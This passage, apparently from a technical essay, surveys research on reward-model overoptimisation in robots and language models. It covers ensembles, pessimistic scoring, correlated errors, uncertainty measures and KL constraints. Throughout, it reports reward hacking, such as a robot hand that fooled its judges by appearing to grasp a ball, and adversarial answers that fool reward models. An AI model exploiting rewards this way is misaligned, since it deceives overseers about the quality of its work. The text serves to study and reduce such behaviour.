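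To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion weights, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they looked for the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest model, the proposed curve explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell them apart. For the two larger models, the proposed curve predicted significantly better when the labels had no noise. Growth proportional to M fitted much worse throughout.

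Under this rule, protection from overoptimisation grows slowly with data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't describe the fall after the peak, so it supplements the earlier curves. Both studies also used a reward model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

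### Can the owner just correct the robot?

One reply is that the owner is watching and can push the arm away if the robot plans a path over the laptop. The robot then updates its reward and plans again. The push provides feedback where the planner exploited an error, which demonstrations recorded in advance can't do.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much such a loop could help in reinforcement learning. If fresh feedback updates the reward model k times, the total distance d is split evenly between the rounds, and α and β stay the same, the final true reward is βd log k higher than with one round. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, one round gives about 1.8 points and four rounds give about 4.3. These assumptions are untested. Under them, each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes repeated retraining as a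 way to slow overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

The reply is convincing if the owner can see the error and the first attempt does no harm. Both conditions hold when the robot carries an empty cup over a closed laptop. With a full cup and an open laptop, the first bad plan may cause damage. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot's hand travels 25 cm in the half second that an owner might need to react. Someone also has to keep watching, because a robot whose reward depends on the wrong feature can perform perfectly throughout the lessons and fail weeks later, when the laptop is on the other side of the table and the owner has left the room.

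Some errors are invisible even to an attentive person. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The people judging it approved, so more feedback of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake.

Repeated feedback can also fail when every judgement is correct. In each round, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, used the true reward to compare them with one another and with the older ones, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted new comparisons very accurately, but the policy still performed poorly. Physical corrections might do better, because a push shows which part of the motion was wrong, while these comparisons were between whole trajectories. But an owner who gives two corrections, as the participants in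 Mehta and Losey's study did, can fix only a few of the places where the reward is wrong, and the planner will search the rest again on its next attempt.

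## Does choosing plans by a pessimistic score prevent this?

A pessimistic score falls when the members of an ensemble disagree, so two high scores can't outweigh one very low score as easily as they can in Mehta and Losey's planner. On the unexplored far side of the table, the three networks gave each state 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3, and the average made a ten-state path look better than the owner's detour. If the planner uses the lowest score instead, that path is worth −3 and the robot takes the detour.

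### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose three reward models give plan A the scores 5, 5 and 5, and plan B the scores 9, 8 and 1.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 | B |
| Lowest member | 5 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 5 | −0.33 | A |
| Average of the worst two members | 5 | 4.5 | A |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Plan B's scores lie 3, 2 and 5 points from their mean, so the variance is (9 + 4 + 25)/3, or 12.67, and the penalty is 6.33.

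The last rule is an example of conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. With three members, a share of one third gives the lowest score, and a share of 100% gives the mean. The share doesn't have to cover a whole number of members. The worst half of three members is one and a half members, so plan B scores (1 + 0.5 × 8)/1.5, or 3.33.

Each pessimistic rule has its own weakness. For the variance penalty, it is that the right weight depends on the scale of the scores. In the table, the choice switches from B to A once the weight exceeds about 0.08. If all the scores were ten times as large, the variance would be a hundred times as large, and the choice would switch at about 0.008. Published weights vary widely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used 0.5 in one experiment, while *Risk-averse Batch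 Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) used 100.

The variance penalty also penalises a plan for unexpectedly high scores. A plan with scores of 6, 6 and 12 beats plan A under every member, but its mean is 8 and its variance is 8, so its penalised score is 4. The lowest-member rule and conditional value at risk never reject a plan that every member scores higher than the alternative.

The lowest-member rule becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows, even if the feedback stays the same. If the members' scores for a plan follow a bell curve, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below it.

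Averaging the networks' scores also offers some protection. In the earlier example with ten good detours and a thousand routes over the laptop, one network's errors raised the highest score among the laptop routes to about 4.24, compared with 3.15 among the detours. If three networks make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores changes these figures to about 2.87 and 3.09, so a detour scores slightly higher. Using the lowest of the three scores instead widens the margin, with the highest score roughly 2.4 among the laptop routes and 3.0 among the detours.

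None of these rules stops the arm from swinging the coffee across the laptop so fast that no state in the plan has the coffee above the laptop. All the ensemble members add up rewards over the same states, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

### Where should the planner take the minimum?

Suppose a plan has two states. One ensemble member scores them 3 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 3. Both give the plan a total of 3, so the minimum over whole trajectories is 3. If the planner instead adds up the lowest score in each state, the total is 0. It would then prefer a plan that both members score 1 and 1, even though both give that plan a total of only 2.

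The state-by-state minimum can also show problems that don't appear in the totals. Suppose a path crosses the laptop and then the owner's papers. One member gives the laptop state −2 and the papers state 3, and the other does the reverse. Both totals are 1, because each member's mistaken 3 outweighs its correct −2. The state-by-state minimum is −4, because it uses the −2 in both states.

The state-by-state minimum is also easier to compute with, because it produces an ordinary reward for each state, which any planner or reinforcement-learning program can use. The whole-trajectory minimum can't be split up like this, but a planner like Mehta and Losey's could handle it by adding a variable t:

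maximise t

subject to R₁(x) ≥ t, R₂(x) ≥ t, R₃(x) ≥ t, s₀ = start and s_H = goal

The solver raises t until it equals the lowest of the three totals. This avoids the kinks in the minimum, which occur where a different member becomes the lowest and would cause trouble for sequential quadratic programming. Mehta and Losey did not test either kind of pessimistic planner.

### Avoiding lava that the designer forgot

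Robotics researchers planned for the worst of several rewards before anyone tried it on language models. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward by hand and tests it on maps with dirt, grass and a target. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never thought about.

The program treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, but only for maps like those in the tests. It gives high probability to any set of reward weights under which the robot's behaviour on those maps would be good. Since the maps contained no lava, the weight on lava could be almost anything. The program samples sets of weights from this posterior and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across these samples.

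In the harder version of the experiment, the robot had only 50 numerical measurements of each cell and no lava detector. The designer's reward was a linear function of these measurements, fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. Lava covered 5% of the new maps. The pessimistic robot entered lava in fewer runs than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target. The pessimistic robot did worse because the classifier's output is not a linear function of the measurements, which made it harder to infer a good reward and the uncertainty about it.

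Another version resembles the earlier problem of a reward based on the wrong feature. Two sensors always agreed on the test maps, but on the new maps one sensor gave lava the same reading as the target and the other gave it the same reading as grass. The program couldn't determine which sensor the designer cared about, so the pessimistic robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared taking the minimum over whole plans with taking it state by state, and the state-by-state version was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because they had only a limited sample of rewards. Suppose each sampled reward has an independent 10% chance of penalising each of three unfamiliar terrains. Only one in a thousand rewards then penalises all three, so a sample of 100 will probably not include one. But the state-by-state minimum only requires that,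 for each terrain, at least one sampled reward penalises it, which is almost certain.

### Pessimistic compared with what?

A program can compare the members' scores only if they share a zero, and under a pessimistic rule the choice of zero also affects what the robot does when it is uncertain. If every member gives the starting position a score of 0, the robot tends to stay there when the members disagree about everything else. If the zero is the behaviour from the designer's tests, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found substantial differences between such choices of zero.

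Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, found the same kind of effect with demonstrations. Their method, BROIL, samples rewards from a posterior and maximises

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × average of the worst cases

where λ is between 0 and 1. For plan B, with the worst third as the worst cases, this gives 6λ + (1 − λ), or 1 + 5λ. Plan A scores 5 for any λ, so the program chooses B only if λ is above 0.8.

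In one test, the program had to decide when to replace parts of an ageing factory machine. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, and this chance grew with the machine's age. With λ = 1, the program never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Values in between greatly reduced the worst losses and raised the average cost only slightly.

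In another test, a demonstrator crossed a grid using only white cells, and the program had to plan from a corner where the shortest way out led through red cells. With λ = 0, it still took a shortcut through a red cell. Some of the sampled rewards made white cells expensive and red cells only slightly more so, which made a long white route the worst option. A simplified example shows how this happens:

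| | White route | Red shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1: red is very bad | −2 | −4 |
| Reward 2: every step is expensive | −10 | −7 |
| Lowest score | −10 | −7 |
| Lowest score relative to the white route | 0 | −2 |

The lowest score favours the shortcut. If the program first subtracts the score of the demonstrated behaviour, here the white route, the shortcut looks worse. BROIL with this subtraction avoided the red cells entirely at λ = 0. A pessimistic planner for the robot arm could likewise subtract each network's score for the owner's trajectory. It would then leave that trajectory only for a plan that does well under all or most of the networks.

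BROIL's original solution method requires a finite set of states and actions and a known model of how actions change the state. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapted the same objective to reinforcement learning, which can handle continuous actions and does not need such a model.

### Tests on language models

Coste and colleagues tested whether pessimistic scores prevent overoptimisation, using Gao and colleagues' setup. Their gold model, which stood in for people, had 7 billion weights, and the language model they optimised had 1.4 billion. The learned reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion weights.

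The gold model labeled the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree, so in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of these labels. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

With best-of-n sampling, the researchers drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. For the 44-million-weight models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The lowest-member rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation with or without noise, while the mean avoided it only without noise. These percentages depend on where the reward scale has its zero, so the shapes of the curves are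 better evidence.

In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour, eliminated the rest. A weight of 0.01 was enough with either rule, without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the weight had to be 0.2, which made the final results significantly worse.

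The researchers also tracked the variance among the members' scores during training. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the language model optimised the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of 0.1. This is direct evidence that optimising the mean leads to answers the members disagree about, and that the penalty largely prevents this.

Performance improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four and changed little with a fifth, which suggests that Mehta and Losey's three networks may be too few for pessimistic planning. Pessimism still helped with larger reward models and more data.

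These results are encouraging, but they all come from one dataset of instructions, and the label errors were random. Real annotators also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, which every member of an ensemble can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues reported less favourable results for ensembles whose members share a pretrained model.

### Can one model do the work of several?

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computing time of one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced both by giving one language model three scoring heads, and they used the lowest of the three scores. Training adjusted the part of the model that the heads shared as well as the heads themselves, whereas the shared part was frozen in Banerjee and Gopalan's experiment.

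Ahmed and colleagues compared a shared reward model with three heads against three separate reward models, all with 1.3 billion weights, and scored the results with a 6.7-billion-weight gold model. Reinforcement learning reached similar gold scores with both, while a single ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation. The shared model also needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model needed three. Ahmed and colleagues chose three heads because, they said, earlier work found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues did report a gap between three and four.

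Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, went further and merged the ensemble's members into one network. They copied parts of a language model eight times, trained the copies to specialise in different inputs, and then averaged the copies' weights, giving 75% of the total to one copy that had processed every input. The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary reward model, whereas an ensemble of four took about four times as long.

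Fu and Xue had GPT-4.1 nano judge pairs of answers from the resulting language models. Their best version won 28.3% of comparisons against the lowest-member ensemble and lost 11.5%, with the rest tied. It won 22.0% against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%. A version that used fewer copies at a time during training lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won. The mean was the hardest ensemble to beat, which doesn't fit well with the results of Coste and colleagues. The merged model didn't prevent overoptimisation either, since its gold scores still declined after their peak.

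Merging the copies also leaves only one score for each plan, so a planner can no longer identify which plans the copies would have scored differently, and a program can't use those differences to choose questions for the owner.

### What caution costs

A pessimistic score penalises every plan that the members disagree about, including good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Suppose a new route for the cup is worth 7 points to the owner, and the networks score it 8, 7 and 2 but all give the old detour 3. The mean would choose the new route, but the lowest-member rule chooses the detour. The owner then never sees the better route and can't approve it, so the networks continue to disagree about it.

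Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, measured this trade-off on simulated robots. Their method learns a range of possible rewards for each trajectory, which is wider for trajectories with few comparisons, and trains a policy to improve its worst cases. In one task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a risky region:

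| Method | Mean reward | Mean of the worst 10% of attempts | Steps in the risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| Five reward models with a risk-averse policy | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

Their method had the best worst cases and spent the least time in the risky region, but its mean reward was the lowest of the three. A swimming robot showed the same pattern, although the differences in mean reward were small there compared with the variation between runs. The region was risky because random disturbances affected the robot's movements there, so some of the benefit came from avoiding unpredictable motion, not from handling uncertainty about what people want.

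An extreme case appears in Singha (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. This method uses an ensemble of value estimates, which predict the total future reward of an action, so it doesn't test an ensemble of reward models. It divides the average estimate by a number that grows with the disagreement among the estimates and among three simulated annotators:

score = average value / (1 + weighted disagreement)

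In a grid with three traps that gave misleading rewards, this method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 attempts. The mean reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Singha describes this drop as intentional, because most of the lost reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal earned 10 points, so an agent that usually got there would probably have averaged more than 1.2. The method may also have discouraged the agent from doing the task.

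Dividing by the disagreement also raises an action's score when its average value is negative. An action with an average value of −6 and a weighted disagreement of 2 gets a score of −2, which beats an action whose estimates are all −3. Singha's guarantee that the score never turns negative assumes that the average value isn't negative. Mehta and Losey's networks give scores between −1 and +1, so a planner that applied this formula to those scores could prefer a bad route because the networks disagree about it.

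## What happens when every reward model makes the same mistake?

Pessimistic scoring works only if at least one member of the ensemble gives a bad plan a low score. Suppose three reward models all give a plan 7 points, but its true reward is 0. The mean and the lowest score are both 7, and the variance penalty is zero. The planner picks this plan over a detour that all three correctly score at 5, and the owner loses 5 points. No other way of combining the scores would help, because any rule that rejected this plan would also reject a plan that deserves its three 7s.

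### How much error does averaging leave?

In practice, members' errors are usually neither identical nor independent. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. We can then split each error into a part that all members share, with variance ρσ², and a part that is the member's own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging m members leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by m:

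variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m

Dividing by σ² and taking the square root gives the fraction of a single member's typical error that remains:

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m)

As the ensemble grows, this fraction approaches √ρ but never falls below it.

| Correlation | Error left with 3 members | With 5 members | With infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 45% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 77% | 71% |
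| 0.65 | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% | 95% |

In the earlier example with ten good detours and a thousand routes over the laptop, averaging three networks with independent errors was just enough for a detour to win. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a laptop route wins instead, with an average score of about 3.65 against 3.13 for the highest-scoring detour. Even with infinitely many networks, a laptop route would still win by about 3.29 to 3.11.

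Disagreement also understates the error, because it reflects only the part of the error that members don't share. If the correlation between members' errors is ρ = 0.9 and a typical error is 1 point, their scores typically spread by only about 0.32 points. A variance penalty lowers two plans' scores equally if the members disagree equally about them, even if one plan has no shared error and the other has a shared error of 7 points.

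Measurements on language models give some idea of how large ρ can be. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with ratings they made themselves. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This estimate may be too high, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error that all the models share. But reward models in an ensemble usually have much more in common than language models from different companies.

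### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles can prevent reward exploitation, and varied how much the members had in common. A reward model for text starts as a language model pretrained on a large collection of general text, which is then fine-tuned to score answers. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

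The reward models learned from human preferences for two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was to write a summary consistent with a news article, and its reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text supports another.

On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models differed much more when picking the best of 16 outputs. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same output only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on the task and model size, compared with 55% to 70% for two models with the same pretraining seed. Random picks would match about 6% of the time.

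The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. In a pretraining ensemble, each member had a different pretraining seed, while in a fine-tuning ensemble, all members started from the same pretrained model. The researchers used each ensemble, and single reward models, to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, then used a larger reward model to judge whether the pick beat an ordinary summary from the same language model. With the largest members and plain averaging, the picks of pretraining ensembles won 90% of these comparisons, those of fine-tuning ensembles 87.3% and those of single reward models 85.3%. Pessimistic rules for combining the members' scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

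Reinforcement learning showed a larger gap when the KL penalty was weak. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models, halving the weight of the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 had these effects on the judge's score:

| Reward used in training | Score at weight 0.05 | Score at weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |

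All three scores fell when the language model was allowed to change more, but the pretraining ensemble's fell least. With larger reward models, the pretraining ensembles' scores did not fall, at least according to this judge.

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs and found five changes that even the pretraining ensembles did not stop. On the assistant task, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the training data to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong. All the ensemble members scored these changes as improvements, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

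### Why were the earlier results better?

In experiments by Coste and colleagues, pessimistic ensembles eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Greater variety among the reward models can't explain this, because they all started from the same pretrained model. That arrangement did worse in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

The labels are a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues used a gold model both to label the training data and to score the results. If the gold model and the learned models all overrate lists, a shift towards lists counts as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences on the first two tasks, but their main judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, to compare the outputs, they found more reward hacking in reinforcement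 learning.

The two groups also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues followed the scores during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty weight. A language model that is still improving may not yet have found all the reward model errors it could exploit.

### Where do shared errors come from?

One reason reward models make the same mistake is that they share a pretrained model, as the comparison of the two kinds of ensemble shows. Gleave and Irving had already suspected this when their own reward ensembles gave poor results. Mehta and Losey's three networks start from random weights, so this reason doesn't apply to them, but they share everything else.

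The three reward models learn from the same data, so if the laptop is on the left in every lesson, all three may learn to keep to the right instead of avoiding the laptop. They also learn from the same owner's feedback. If the owner can't reach as far as the goal, even a hundred models would all learn to stop short of it.

The Reddit summaries show how a search can magnify a slight human tendency. People preferred summaries that were a little longer and copied a little more, but the trained language model took both tendencies far beyond anything in the preference data. Lists are harder to explain because the raters had no clear overall preference for them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The reward models may have learned to favour lists because of something that often appears with them, or because of what the models retained from pretraining.

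All members also use the same rule for how people choose. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen when that rule is combined with an incomplete list of features. A robot arm carrying a coffee mug could learn only how much a person cared about the mug's distance from the table. When someone pushed the arm to keep the mug upright, the robot treated the push as evidence about that distance, so it changed the weight on the wrong feature and its path began to oscillate. An ensemble of such robots would have made the same kind of error, because none would have had information about tilt.

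### Can a robot tell that an input is missing?

Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot estimate β, the reliability number in the choice rule, instead of fixing it in advance. If a person's behaviour looks nearly random under every reward the robot can represent, those rewards probably leave out something the person cares about.

For a correction, the program compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two pushes. Suppose the model's only feature is height above the table, and treat the push as a simple force. If the person pushes down and also sideways with a force of 1, the sideways part doesn't affect the height, so the difference is 1² = 1. With the same downward push and a sideways force of 4, the difference is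 4² = 16, so the estimate of β is one-sixteenth as large. The researchers ran trials in which they told people what to correct, and used them to work out how likely a given estimate is when the model includes the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The robot uses these likelihoods to decide how far to change its weights. If the push almost certainly concerns a feature missing from the model, the robot leaves the weights nearly unchanged.

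The same idea applies to whole demonstrations. In one example, the robot's reward features covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but the demonstrator kept the cup away from a person's body. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over all possible weights and assigned the lowest values of β. It could then stop and ask for clarification, although it still couldn't identify the missing feature.

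This check becomes weaker as the reward model becomes more flexible. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with many possible rewards can usually find one that fits a given input, and would need much more input to find that none of them fits it all. A neural network that receives all the joint positions could probably fit almost any single push. An engineer could instead hold back some of the owner's answers and test the ensemble on them. If every member predicts a 95% chance that the owner will choose the first path, but the owner does so only 60% of the time, the members share an error. This test can reveal errors only in the kinds of behaviour the owner has judged.

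In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for a different gap, in which the robot already measures a feature but the demonstrations leave its role in the reward unclear. If a person cares about a feature, its value should vary little across demonstrations, so the robot treats wide variation as a sign that it should ask about the feature. It names the feature in plain language and requests a demonstration that addresses it. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this method recovered the reward better than random queries or passively collecting demonstrations. But a feature can also stay constant by accident. If the owner always passes on the right because the laptop is always on the left, the cup's side of the table doesn't vary, so this test would give the robot no reason to ask about it.

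### Do more varied members help?

Pretraining ensembles show that variety helps, but pretraining five large models is expensive. Combining models that different companies have already built is cheaper, but results from Kim and colleagues suggest that it gives less variety than one might expect. On a leaderboard of 71 language models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, but about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Choosing more accurate models for an ensemble can therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

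*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a correct model is of little use if the vote can't identify it. Part of the gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote, and answering legal questions is different from scoring plans.

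Engineers can also create variety inside one reward model. Fu and Xue trained copies of a model's layers to specialise, then merged them. During reinforcement learning, their versions with four or six copies active at a time generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four models that differed only in random seed. But the copies all came from one pretrained model, and the gold model had learned from the same preference data. The gold scores therefore can't show whether the method removes errors that those data cause in every model.

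### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why their ensembles missed the shift towards lists and longer summaries. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions, but they underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the cup example, three networks that learned "further right is better" will all give high scores at the far right edge of the table. A measure of distance from the training data could raise the uncertainty estimate there even though the networks agree.

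Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a measure into a single reward model that compares two answers directly. It predicts the difference in reward and divides it by

u = √(1 + c φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers the network computes to describe the pair of answers, and c is a constant. The matrix Σ has small values in directions where the training pairs gave a lot of evidence and large values where they gave little. Suppose c is 1 and φ has length 1. If φ points in a well-covered direction where Σ is 0.01, u is about 1.005. If it points in a direction the training data never covered and Σ is 1, u is about 1.41. A predicted difference of 2 points then becomes 1.99 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, and the predicted probability of preferring the first answer is 0.88 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

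The researchers trained this model on 6,766 comparisons and sent the pairs with the highest u to DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before it judges. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 89.1%, so u helped find the pairs that the reward model got wrong. On a harder test, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9% with pairs chosen by u and to 77.1% with random pairs.

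The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a language model. On one test of its answers, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when about 18% of the comparisons went to the judge. With random selection, it was 28.5%. They did not compare their measure with an ensemble, so these results don't show which is better at finding errors. The second judge may also share the reward model's mistakes, since accurate language models tend to make similar ones.

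The definition of distance matters too. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared three measures on a reward model's internal representations of answers and reported that only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated answers that exploited the reward from normal ones. This measure divides each deviation by how much the data ordinarily vary in that direction. If the owner's paths typically vary by 10 cm sideways but only 1 cm in height, a path 5 cm to the side is half a unit away and a path 5 cm higher is five units away, although ordinary distance treats them the same.

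Measuring a path's distance from the training data can reveal extrapolation but not errors in the feedback itself. If an owner's demonstrations stop short of the goal because the owner couldn't reach any further, a path that also stops short will be close to those demonstrations. Distance also fails to flag a spilled cup when the network's inputs don't show the coffee. A distance penalty, like a pessimistic score, also lowers the ratings of good new routes along with bad ones.

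### Searching for the errors first

Another approach is to search for outputs that fool the reward model and use them as training examples. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with two reward models, a target R₁ and a second model R₂. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that maximise

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ must stay above the average score of an ordinary answer and λ is usually greater than 1. The result is an answer that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. The researchers then pair it with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and train a new reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

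They also attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion weights. Human judges confirmed that the attacked model preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to answers without punctuation.

Training on these examples made reward models harder to exploit. In experiments with human preference data, the language models' answers kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with ordinary reward models. Their peak quality rose only slightly, though, and the whole process took about three times as much computing. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

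In the experiments, the gap between the two models' scores had almost no relation to the gold score for ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but for adversarial answers a larger gap tended to go with a lower gold score (−0.70). A penalty for disagreement may therefore mostly add noise while a language model's answers are still ordinary, and become useful once the model starts to exploit the reward.

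A robot could run a similar search for trajectories that one network scores high and another scores low. The owner could then judge them in a simulation before the arm moves. The robot shouldn't automatically label them as bad, because the low score might be the mistake.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models wrongly rate highly. Its objective even steers the search away from such answers. With λ = 10, a value they tried, a plan that both models score 7 gets 7 − 70 = −63, while a plan with scores of 7 and 2 gets 7 − 20 = −13. The second plan therefore ranks higher, even if the true reward of the first is 0.

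## Which constraints limit the damage from a wrong reward?

A constraint can exclude a plan that every reward model overrates, as long as the constraint is based on something other than their scores. The mistakes it misses also depend on what it is based on.

| Constraint | What someone has to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, force or workspace | Which harms are possible | Harms nobody foresaw |
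| Limits on departure from known behaviour | Examples of acceptable behaviour | Errors close to those examples |
| Caps and thresholds on the reward | Which scores are trustworthy | Errors that all reward models share |
| Constraints learned from people | What people find unacceptable | Errors in the learned constraint |

### Limits on speed, force and workspace

Physical limits hold no matter how wrong the reward is. If the designer excludes the space above the laptop from the workspace, no error in the networks can send the cup there. Some limits also reduce harms that nobody listed. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed limit cuts the maximum energy of a collision to a quarter, whether the arm hits a person, a vase or a lamp.

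But a designer has to foresee at least the kind of harm, since an arm can pour coffee over the owner's papers without breaking any of these limits. An excluded zone also has to move when the laptop does, so the system needs a camera or some other way to locate the laptop.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Designers who can't list the possible harms may still have examples of acceptable behaviour. Language models and many trained policies choose their behaviour at random from a probability distribution, so engineers can limit the KL divergence from the original distribution. Training then maximises

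average score − w × KL

where w is the price of each nat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the solution:

new probability of x = original probability of x × exp(score of x / w) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If engineers set a fixed limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it, the solution has the same form, but they choose w so that the divergence equals the limit.

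Suppose a policy takes the detour 99% of the time and the route over the laptop 1% of the time, and the learned reward wrongly gives the laptop route 3 points more. The laptop route's probability rises to about 4% with w = 2, 17% with w = 1, and 80% with w = 0.5. A route that the original policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

The penalty also limits how much the search can gain from errors. Let e be the error in a score, and let G be the increase in the average error when the search changes the behaviour. Suppose the errors have light tails under the original behaviour, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. The exact condition, called sub-Gaussian, is that for every number t, the average of exp(t(e − average error)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A bell curve with standard deviation σ satisfies this. The bound then takes four steps:

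1. For any quantity h, the average of h under the new behaviour is at most KL + log(average of exp h under the original behaviour). This is a standard inequality named after Donsker and Varadhan.
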